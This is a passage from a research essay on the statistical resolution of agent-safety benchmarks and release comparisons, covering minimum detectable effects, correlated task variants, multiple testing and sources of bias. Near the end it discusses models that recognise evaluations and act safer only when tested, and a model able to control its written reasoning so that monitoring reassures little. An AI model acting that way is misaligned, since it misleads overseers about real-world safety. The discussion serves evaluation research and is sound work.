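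*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an intermediate case. It asks agents to forecast which of several laboratory experiments would give the highest results, and scores each forecast by its rank correlation with the measurements. Across nine agents on 86 tasks, 20% of the variance in single-run scores was run noise, and 49% came from particular agents doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks. When two of these agents are compared, the variation they share cancels, and run noise makes up 20/69, or 29%, of the remaining variance. Unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the interval by 16%, as would adding 41% more tasks.

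Repeated runs seem to help more when the two agents are closely related. Tu and colleagues also ran one model, GPT-6 Astra, at two levels of reasoning effort. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.105 wide on 100 tasks, which implies a paired variance of about 0.072. In repeated runs on 29 tasks, the run noise at the higher setting was about 0.022. If it was the same at the lower setting, run noise made up roughly 60% of the paired variance. This estimate is rough because the measured noise has a wide margin of error.

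The following table applies these shares to the 100-task example. The single-run variance is 0.16 in every row, so the MDE with one run per task is 11.2 points.

| Where the share comes from | Share of paired variance due to tasks | MDE with 10 runs (points) | MDE with unlimited runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two training runs from one checkpoint (Wang) | 3% | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| The 100-task example | 19% | 5.8 | 4.9 |
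| One model at two effort levels (Tu and colleagues) | about 40% | about 7.5 | about 7 |
| Different forecasting agents (Tu and colleagues) | 71% | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| One model, two feedback formats (qwen3-coder) | 95% | 10.9 | 10.9 |

Ten runs per task can thus cut the MDE by nearly two thirds or hardly at all, depending on ω². The developer can estimate ω² from a pilot with two or more runs of each version.

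Run noise may also be concentrated in a few tasks. In the repeated forecasting runs, four of the 29 tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between repeats. A developer could save money by repeating unstable tasks more often than stable ones. The developer should identify the unstable tasks in a separate pilot and average each task's runs before comparing the versions, so that tasks with more runs don't count for more.

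### Agent studies that calculated their own resolution

Sethi calculates that the 60-task comparisons of add-ons would have needed 157 tasks to detect a true 5-point gain with 80% power. This assumes that no task gets worse. If 7.5% of tasks improved and 2.5% got worse, the average gain would still be 5 points, but the paired formula gives about 310 tasks.

Bootstrap intervals can be misleading on a small suite, as one of Sethi's results shows. On 60 household tasks in a text-based simulation, an add-on fixed four failures and caused none. The bootstrap interval for the gain excluded zero, running from 1.7 to 13.3 points, but the exact test gives p = 0.125. A bootstrap interval includes zero only if enough of the resampled suites show no gain, and with four changes in 60 tasks, only 1.6% of resamples contain none of the changes. The bootstrap, like the asymptotic McNemar test, can therefore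 give a significant result after only four changes in the same direction.

Sethi also looked at which tasks had changed. On 60 arithmetic problems, the only gain under any add-on was on the one problem where identical requests at temperature 0 had returned different answers, so it was probably run noise. When a comparison depends on a few changed verdicts, rerunning those tasks with the old version is a way to check for such noise with little compute.

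A claim about a method of improving agents needs a different kind of sample, made up of independent attempts to apply the method. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to discover. Each model revised its scaffold twice after seeing its results on five games, and the researchers scored the scaffolds on 20 other games. Over 27 independent attempts, the two revisions raised the average score by 2.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with an interval from −1.4 to 7.4.

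In the re-analysis, 27 attempts can detect an average gain of 6.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the formula. Unlimited repeats of each test would lower this only to about 5.9 points, because results differed so much between attempts. One attempt gained 33 points and another lost 15.

This calculation assumes that every scaffold's score has a standard deviation of 4.0 points between repeats, as it did for the one scaffold that Lehmann and Vahdati tested ten times. They call this assumption untested. If the standard deviation were 8 points, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable gain to about 2.1.

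Repeats are much more useful for judging one particular revision. Three new tests before and after revision confirmed one large gain of 31 points (interval 10 to 52) and one large loss of 17 points (interval 5 to 28). A developer comparing two releases is also judging one particular change, since both versions already exist and only their behavior is in question.

A developer who claims that a new *training method* makes agents safer would have to train several models with it. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, show how many repetitions such a claim can take. They studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, stored skills, memory or scaffold, and ran each method at least eight times per model and benchmark. In nine published papers, new methods beat their strongest rivals by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a true margin of that size would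 take 5 to 23 independent runs of each method, depending on the benchmark. Only 6 of the 171 published results averaged more than one run. On the noisiest benchmark, with one run per method, the best of four methods ranked first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

Large gains, which small tests can detect, can also come from quirks of the grader. For each gain, Zeng and colleagues added to the original agent only the one-sentence rule that seemed most responsible. This recovered a median of 90% of the gain, typically because the rule suited a quirk such as the grader accepting only one answer format. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A large drop in a release's unsafe rate could likewise come from a change in wording that the grader classifies as a refusal, and a significance test would not reveal this.

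### What carries over to successive releases

These studies measured capability, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. Li and colleagues' comparison of old and new versions in nine model families provides a rough check on the noise assumptions in the 100-task example. Their comparison used 40 scenarios, and the widths of its intervals imply standard errors of about 6.0 points for the change in Grok and 7.2 for the change in Gemini Pro. With 40 tasks, the example's standard error would be 6.3 points, so its assumptions are reasonable for at least these two pairs of releases.

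The correlation of 0.92 between the calme models probably doesn't carry over to agents. Those two models disagree on only 3% of questions, so their results can contain almost no noise between runs. In repeated-run experiments, the same agent often gets different results on 10% to 25% of tasks from one run to the next, and a near-identical successor will differ from it at least as often. The correlation between successive agent releases should therefore be closer to that of a typical pair of models on a leaderboard. It could rise considerably if the developer averages several runs.

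How much averaging helps depends on how evenly the update affects the tasks. Wang's two training runs from one checkpoint suggest that related models differ only slightly on each task, but safety training often targets a known weakness and may completely change the results on a few tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 scaffold revisions had uneven effects even without such a target. Averaged over all 27 attempts, scores rose on 13 of the 20 games that did not guide the revisions and fell on the other seven, with changes ranging from +20 to −15 points. The average gain on the five games that did guide the revisions was 8.4 points, three times the gain on the other 20. A developer who trains against the tasks in its own suite should expect a similar gap.

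The same 4-point fall in the unsafe rate can therefore call for different next steps:

| | Every task becomes 4 points safer | Four of 100 tasks go from always unsafe to always safe |
|---|---|---|
| ω² | 0 | 0.038 |
| Effect of more runs | Eventually establish the change for both the suite and the wider class | Establish the change for the suite only |
| MDE for the wider class, unlimited runs | 0 | 5.5 points |
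| Best use of further budget | More runs or more tasks | New tasks like the four that changed |

A developer can tell these cases apart by running each task several times and comparing the two releases on each task, not only on average.

A category's share of the failures depends partly on how much of the test suite it makes up. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent-safety runs. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the classifiable task pairs, so their large share of the successes doesn't show that they are the main weakness. A developer who wants to know where a release became safer should compare the two versions' unsafe rates within each category rather than each category's share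 of the failures.

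## What existing agent-safety suites and release reports can resolve

AgentHarm, the suite that contains the passport-forger task, has 440 harmful tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. That is more than four times as many tasks as in the 100-task example, but Andriushchenko and colleagues made them from only 110 separate behaviours, ten per category, with four tasks for each.

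### Four variants of one request

The "detailed" variant contains the whole request, and the "open-ended" variant leaves out some of the details. Each has a second version with a hint about which tool to call first. All four variants of the passport task involve the same crime, so an agent that refuses one will probably refuse the others, and an update that makes it refuse will probably change all four verdicts. The verdicts can still differ if the agent is willing but not very capable, because the hint makes the task easier and the missing details make it harder.

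Later work may use only part of the suite. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, a study of a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the agent, used 176 harmful tasks for testing and 32 for development. At four variants each, that would be 44 and 8 behaviours. (The AgentHarm paper itself lists a public test set of 264 tasks, or 66 behaviours.)

If the paired differences of two variants have a correlation of ρ, the design effect for groups of four is 1 + 3ρ. With one run per task and a discordance rate of 20%, two releases would give these results:

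| Correlation between variants | Effective size of the 440 tasks | MDE (points) | Effective size of the 176 tasks | MDE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 6.0 | 176 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 338 | 6.8 | 135 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 176 | 9.4 | 70 | 14.9 |
| 0.9 | 119 | 11.5 | 48 | 18.2 |

The correlation depends partly on run noise, because variants can share a real change but not the random variation in a single run. In the 100-task example, real changes made up 19% of the paired variance. Even if the variants shared every real change, their correlation would be only 0.19, and the MDE on 440 tasks would be about 7.5 points. A correlation of 0.9 requires each version to behave almost the same way on every run of a task, and the update to fix or break whole behaviours. Averaging ten runs per task would raise the correlation in the example to 0.70, so variants add less information as runs per task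 increase.

AgentHarm is cheap to rerun. In September 2024, one pass over its 264 public tasks cost $1 to $4 with GPT-4o, plus up to $0.50 for grading. Adding new behaviours takes much more work. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote every task by hand and had a second person review it, after finding that language models produced unrealistic ones. Using the example's variances, and assuming that all variants of a behaviour share every real change, ten runs instead of one would lower the MDE on the 264 tasks from 8.6 to 6.3 points. More runs could not bring it below 6.0 points, because the tasks cover only 66 behaviours.

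Published intervals can be used to check these figures. Choi and colleagues report a Wilson interval for every rate, and the Wilson formula gives about plus or minus 7 points for a rate of 50% on 176 tasks. Under Wang's rule for predicting the noise from the score, the MDE is about 1.4 (2.8/1.96) times the interval's half-width, or 10.5 points. The paired formula gives the same answer with a discordance rate of 25%. Both calculations treat the 176 tasks as independent. If the tasks amounted to only 44 independent behaviours, the interval would be plus or minus 14 points and the MDE about 21.

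The intervals are even wider in Li and colleagues' survey of safety suites, which ran 50 AgentHarm tasks on each model. Qwen 3.5 35B completed 16% of them, with an interval from 8% to 29%. The 50 tasks could come from as few as 13 behaviours.

### One harm category at a time

Refusal rates on AgentHarm vary between harm categories, so a developer will want to know whether a new version has changed and in which categories. Each category has ten behaviours. The exact test needs at least six changed verdicts, so with one task per behaviour, the observed unsafe rate in a category has to move by at least 60 points before the test can detect a change. For 80% power, the true change has to be about 67 points.

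The 40 tasks in the category are four variants of each of ten behaviours, so they are not independent. If they were, a true change of about 19 points would be enough, provided that no task moved the other way. Suppose the update fixes two behaviours and all four variants of each become safe. Counted as tasks, the result is eight improvements and no deteriorations, which gives p = 0.008. Counted as behaviours, it is two improvements out of ten, with p = 0.5. A developer who reported the first figure would be claiming a significant improvement in fraud, for example, on the basis of two requests.

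Testing eleven categories also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the categories are independent, an update that changes nothing will still show a significant change in at least one category 43% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. An observed change must then exceed 2.84 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises the MDE by 31% and the number of tasks needed by 72%. With ten behaviours per category, the exact test would need at least nine changes in the same direction, and 80% power would require a true change of about 92 percentage points.

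*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and is never less sensitive. The developer ranks the eleven p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. This helps if an update changed many categories, but hardly at all if it changed one, because the smallest p-value has to pass Bonferroni's threshold. A category with eight changes in the same direction (p = 0.008) could pass only after five other categories had passed.

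A suite built to detect changes by category would have to be much larger. At a discordance rate of 20%, detecting a 10-point change in a single category takes about 150 independent tasks. A Bonferroni correction for eleven categories raises that to about 260 per category, or more than 2,800 in total.

When looking for deteriorations, the developer can reasonably skip the correction and instead write new tasks in any category that looks worse at the uncorrected 5% level, then run both versions on them. A false alarm then leads to some extra testing, whereas the correction could hide a real deterioration. A public claim that the new version improved in a particular category still needs either the correction or a test on fresh tasks.

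### Larger suites

Several suites are larger than AgentHarm. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) has 250 harmful tasks for agents that use websites, such as posting misinformation in a forum, each matched with a safe task. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has 2,653 cases in which a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to harm. According to Li and colleagues, Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 test cases, SafePro (2026, on professional work) has 275, and AgentLAB (2026, on attacks that unfold over many steps) has 644.

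The following MDEs are for one run per task, in percentage points, and treat all tasks as independent:

| Suite | Tasks | d = 10% | d = 20% | d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARC-Bench | 110 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| AgentHarm, 176-task split | 176 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| SafeArena | 250 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| SafePro | 275 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| AgentHarm, all tasks | 440 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| AgentLAB | 644 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
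| AURA-Eval | 1,249 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| AgentHazard | 2,653 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

If two releases disagree on 20% of tasks, only the last three suites can reliably detect a 4-point change with one run per task. Even that is optimistic, because the large suites use the same environments for multiple cases. Agent-SafetyBench has about six cases for each of its 349 environments, and AgentLAB has 23 for each of its 28. Even a correlation of 0.1 between paired differences within an environment would raise the MDE at 20% disagreement from 2.8 to 3.4 points for Agent-SafetyBench and from 4.9 to 8.8 points for AgentLAB.

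A published result can also use fewer tasks than the suite contains. Most rows of results in *AgentHazard* are consistent with a subset of 1,000 cases. For example, the category percentages for Qwen2.5-72B in one agent framework correspond to 241 harmful runs out of 1,000, with 95 to 115 cases in each of the ten categories. With 1,000 cases, the MDE at 20% discordance is 4.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the full suite. Within a single category, the MDE is about the same as in the 100-task example.

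The sample size behind the *SafeArena* results is similarly unclear. Tur and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the 250 harmful tasks and Qwen-2 27.3%, but no whole number of tasks out of 250 gives either percentage. Both percentages fit 150 tasks (52 and 41 completed), which is how many of the harmful tasks people wrote without a language model's help. They also fit an average over three runs of all 250. At 20% discordance, the MDE is about 10 points for 150 tasks and less than 8 for three runs of 250. Publishing the counts would show which applies.

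### What release reports disclose

These comparisons come from the executive summaries of Anthropic's release reports and from press and blog accounts, which quote the figures without error bars. A full report may contain counts that its summary omits, so "not computable" applies only to the figures as quoted.

| Release and predecessor | Test | Result | Size as quoted | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
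| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | Prompt injection, by the security firm Gray Swan | Attack success 2.0%, previously 5.5% | 15 attempts, no number of scenarios | Not computable |
| Opus 5 | Prompt injection in a browser | Attack success 0% | 129 scenarios | From zero to about 6% in the next release |
| Mythos 5.1 and recent Claude models | Malicious coding and computer use | "Comparable" refusal rates | None | Not computable |
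| Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Coding and computer-use safety | Mythos 5 between the other two | None | Not computable |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Malicious computer use | Refusals 88.34%, previously 88.39% | None | Not computable |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompt injection | Benchmark scores | None | Not computable |
| Gemini 3 and earlier models | Prompt injection | Relative improvement only | None | Not computable |

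The first two rows come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% is large in relative terms, but how convincing it is depends on the number of scenarios, which is missing. Detecting such a change with 80% power would take about 460 independent scenarios per version if the two versions' failures overlapped only by chance, and about 220 if Opus 4.8 also failed every scenario that Opus 5 failed.

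A scenario attempted 15 times still counts as one scenario. If the rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, then single attempts succeeded about 0.38% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.13% against Opus 5. Comparing those two rates would take about 6,900 single attempts per version, the same number as in 460 scenarios of 15 attempts. Repeated attempts make it possible to observe a rare failure in a few hundred scenarios, but they don't reduce the total number of attempts needed.

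No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, so the rule of three puts its attack success rate below about 2.3% for scenarios of that kind. A comparison with its successor can detect only an increase in that rate, and the successor's true rate would have to be about 6% for the comparison to have 80% power.

In its September 2026 summary, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models. In June, it wrote that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on such tests. Without a margin, a reader can't tell whether "comparable" means within 1 point or within 10. Anthropic was more exact about factual accuracy in the September summary, where it described a score as slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within error bars. It also classified a test of influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the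 test appeared saturated. The report on the next versions again has sections on agentic safety and prompt injection, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The refusal rates for Opus 4.6 and 4.5, which come from a secondary account, Coder Legion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, differ by 0.05 points. If both versions had the same number of runs, each graded as a refusal or not, a gap that small requires at least about 1,700 runs per version. The rates don't show whether those runs covered 1,700 different tasks or repeated 100 tasks 17 times, and the MDE depends on which. At 20% discordance, 1,700 separate tasks would give an MDE of about 3 points. With the variances of the 100-task example, 100 tasks repeated 17 times would give an MDE of about 5.4 points for the wider class of tasks and 2.4 points for those 100 tasks alone.

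The OpenAI and Google rows describe older models. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave prompt-injection scores but did not show how attack success changed over repeated attempts, and Google's report on Gemini 3 gave improvements over earlier models but not absolute attack success rates for each kind of product. A relative improvement can't be checked without the absolute rates, because the number of tasks needed depends on them. In an unpaired comparison, detecting a halving from 40% to 20% takes about 80 tasks per version, while detecting one from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300.

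### Nine disclosures and one exact count

In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures by leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly results for related prompts were correlated, so readers could not calculate an effective sample size for any of them. Kaur plans to publish the full audit separately.

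One of the nine is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early chat model. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. However, users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt. If all such responses came from those four prompts, there were between 4 and 20 of them among 1,640 responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Anthropic mentioned that one of the prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which is the kind of correlation that Kaur wants developers to report as a number.

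Kaur's proposed reporting template includes the number of trials, the number of harmful outcomes, the runs per prompt, the correlation, and a minimum detectable effect chosen in advance. Developers already have nearly all of this when they finish an evaluation. The template mainly covers the case of a single model that shows no failures. When comparing two releases with one run per task, developers should also report how many tasks improved and how many got worse, so that readers can check the result.

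### Changes that break the pairing

A paired comparison attributes the difference between two sets of results to the model. If anything else changed between the two tests, the difference includes that effect too. This *bias* shifts the expected result in one direction, and additional runs make the estimate more precise without removing the shift.

Developers can easily change the scaffold by accident because they update it along with the model. In *AgentHazard*, Feng and colleagues ran the same models in several agent frameworks. Attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded 57.8% of the time in Claude Code, 64.1% in OpenClaw and 74.7% in IFlow. Moving this model from Claude Code to IFlow would therefore raise its attack success rate by about 17 points, with no change to the model itself.

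Keeping the scaffold fixed removes this bias, but the answer may still depend on which scaffold the developer chose. The results for two successive Kimi models point in opposite directions:

| Framework | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 71.1% | 50.0% | −21.1 |
| Claude Code | 24.6% | 78.3% | +53.7 |

With about 1,000 cases per result, both changes are far too large to be due to chance. K2.5 is much safer than K2 in one framework and much more dangerous in the other, so any comparison of their safety has to specify the framework.

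The system prompt and any external filters are also part of the scaffold. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat product than without them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing one release's Fable with another's Mythos would mix the effect of the safeguards with that of the update. Anthropic states in its report which of the two each test used.

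Changing the grading rule can shift the unsafe rate as much as changing the scaffold. On *SafeArena*, GPT-4o completed 34.7% of harmful tasks but attempted or completed 68.7%, so its unsafe rate nearly doubles if attempts count. On AgentHarm, Choi and colleagues counted every task the agent didn't refuse as unsafe, including failed attempts, while Li and colleagues counted only those on which it got the full score for carrying out the harmful request.

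If the set of tasks has changed, the developer can compare the versions only on the tasks that both attempted. A scoring rule can change the set without anyone noticing. *SafeArena* has a safety score that counts a harmful task only if the agent could complete the matching safe task. Suppose the old version completes 100 of the 250 safe tasks and the new version completes 140, with 80 in common. The two scores then cover different sets of harmful tasks, and only 80 tasks can be paired. At 20% discordance, the MDE would be 14 points, compared with 7.9 if all 250 could be paired.

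Training on the test tasks makes an update look safer than it is. Andriushchenko and colleagues keep 132 AgentHarm tasks private so that evaluators can check for this. If the unsafe rate falls further on the public tasks than on the private ones, the model may have learned the public ones. However, this check compares two noisy changes. With 264 public and 132 private tasks, the smallest gap it can reliably detect between them is about 13 percentage points, assuming that results are independent across tasks and 20% of tasks change outcome between releases. If results for variants of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable gap is about 21 points.

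An attack refined against the old version may fail against the new one because its wording no longer fits, even though a fresh attack would work just as well. A fair comparison gives the attacker the same time and budget against each version. Choosing tasks because the old version failed them can also make the new version look safer when it isn't. If a model has a 50% chance of failing each of 40 tasks, it will fail about 20 of them in one run. If those 20 tasks become the suite, an unchanged model's failure rate will appear to drop from 100% to about 50%. The developer can avoid this by running the old version again on the chosen tasks and discarding the runs used to choose them.

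The hardest bias to remove arises when a model recognises the test. Kaur points out that models can behave differently when they infer that they are being evaluated. Suppose both releases are unsafe on 20% of tasks in real use, but the new one recognises one test task in five and acts safely on all of those. Its measured unsafe rate will be 16%, a 4-point improvement on the test with no improvement in real use. This comparison would show a significant improvement about 17% of the time with 100 tasks and 99% of the time with 2,000.

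Reading the model's written reasoning may reveal some of this, and Anthropic searched its training data for Mythos 5.1 for signs that the model was aware of graders. But Anthropic also found that the model was among its most capable at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so finding no such remarks is only limited reassurance. Making test tasks harder to distinguish from real use addresses the cause more directly.

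### Whether validity matters more than power

Some researchers would say that calculating power is a distraction, since bias can produce a false result of any size. In their view, *validity* matters instead, meaning whether the test measures the danger that agents pose in real use. Good evidence supports this concern. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe AgentHarm's simulated tools as stand-ins for harm that make the tasks easier and less realistic. Kaur compared the prompts in two chat-safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. Kaur adds that the real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

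The strongest evidence appears to come from Li and colleagues, who tested 12 models on four agent-safety suites and found almost no agreement between the suites' rankings (0.10 on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, but the prompt-injection attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against both 100% of the time.

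Low statistical power probably explains part of this disagreement. Ten of the 11 models with an AgentHarm result scored between 4% and 20% on 50 tasks, with intervals at least 12 points wide, so much of their order could be due to chance. On InjecAgent, a second prompt-injection suite, ten of the 12 models tied at zero. The AgentDojo results also need checking. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, while Grok 4.20, the least safe model on two of the other suites, ranked safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues interpret this as real vulnerability in models that follow all instructions well. The same pattern would appear if someone had read AgentDojo's score the wrong way round, and correcting that error would make the rankings agree much better.

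Invalid tests also distort a comparison of two releases less than they distort a single score. If an artificial environment lowers the measured risk of both versions by the same 5 points, the difference between them stays the same. If it halves both the measured change and the number of tasks on which the versions get different results, the difference still has the right sign, but detecting it takes twice as many tasks. The harmful biases are those that affect one version more than the other, for example because it runs in a new scaffold or recognises tests better.

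Whether a developer should work next on validity or on power therefore depends on which error is larger. Suppose the comparison has an unknown bias of 2 points. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error is 4 points and the typical total error is √(4² + 2²), or 4.5 points. Removing the bias would reduce the total only to 4.0, while quadrupling the number of tasks would reduce it to 2.8. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.9 points and the total error is 2.2. Doubling the suite again would hardly change that total, but removing the bias would cut it to 0.9. The objection is therefore right about the largest suites. For a suite of 100 tasks, chance is still the bigger problem unless the scaffold, the grader or the tasks have changed, and a developer can usually prevent those changes with little effort by rerunning the old version.
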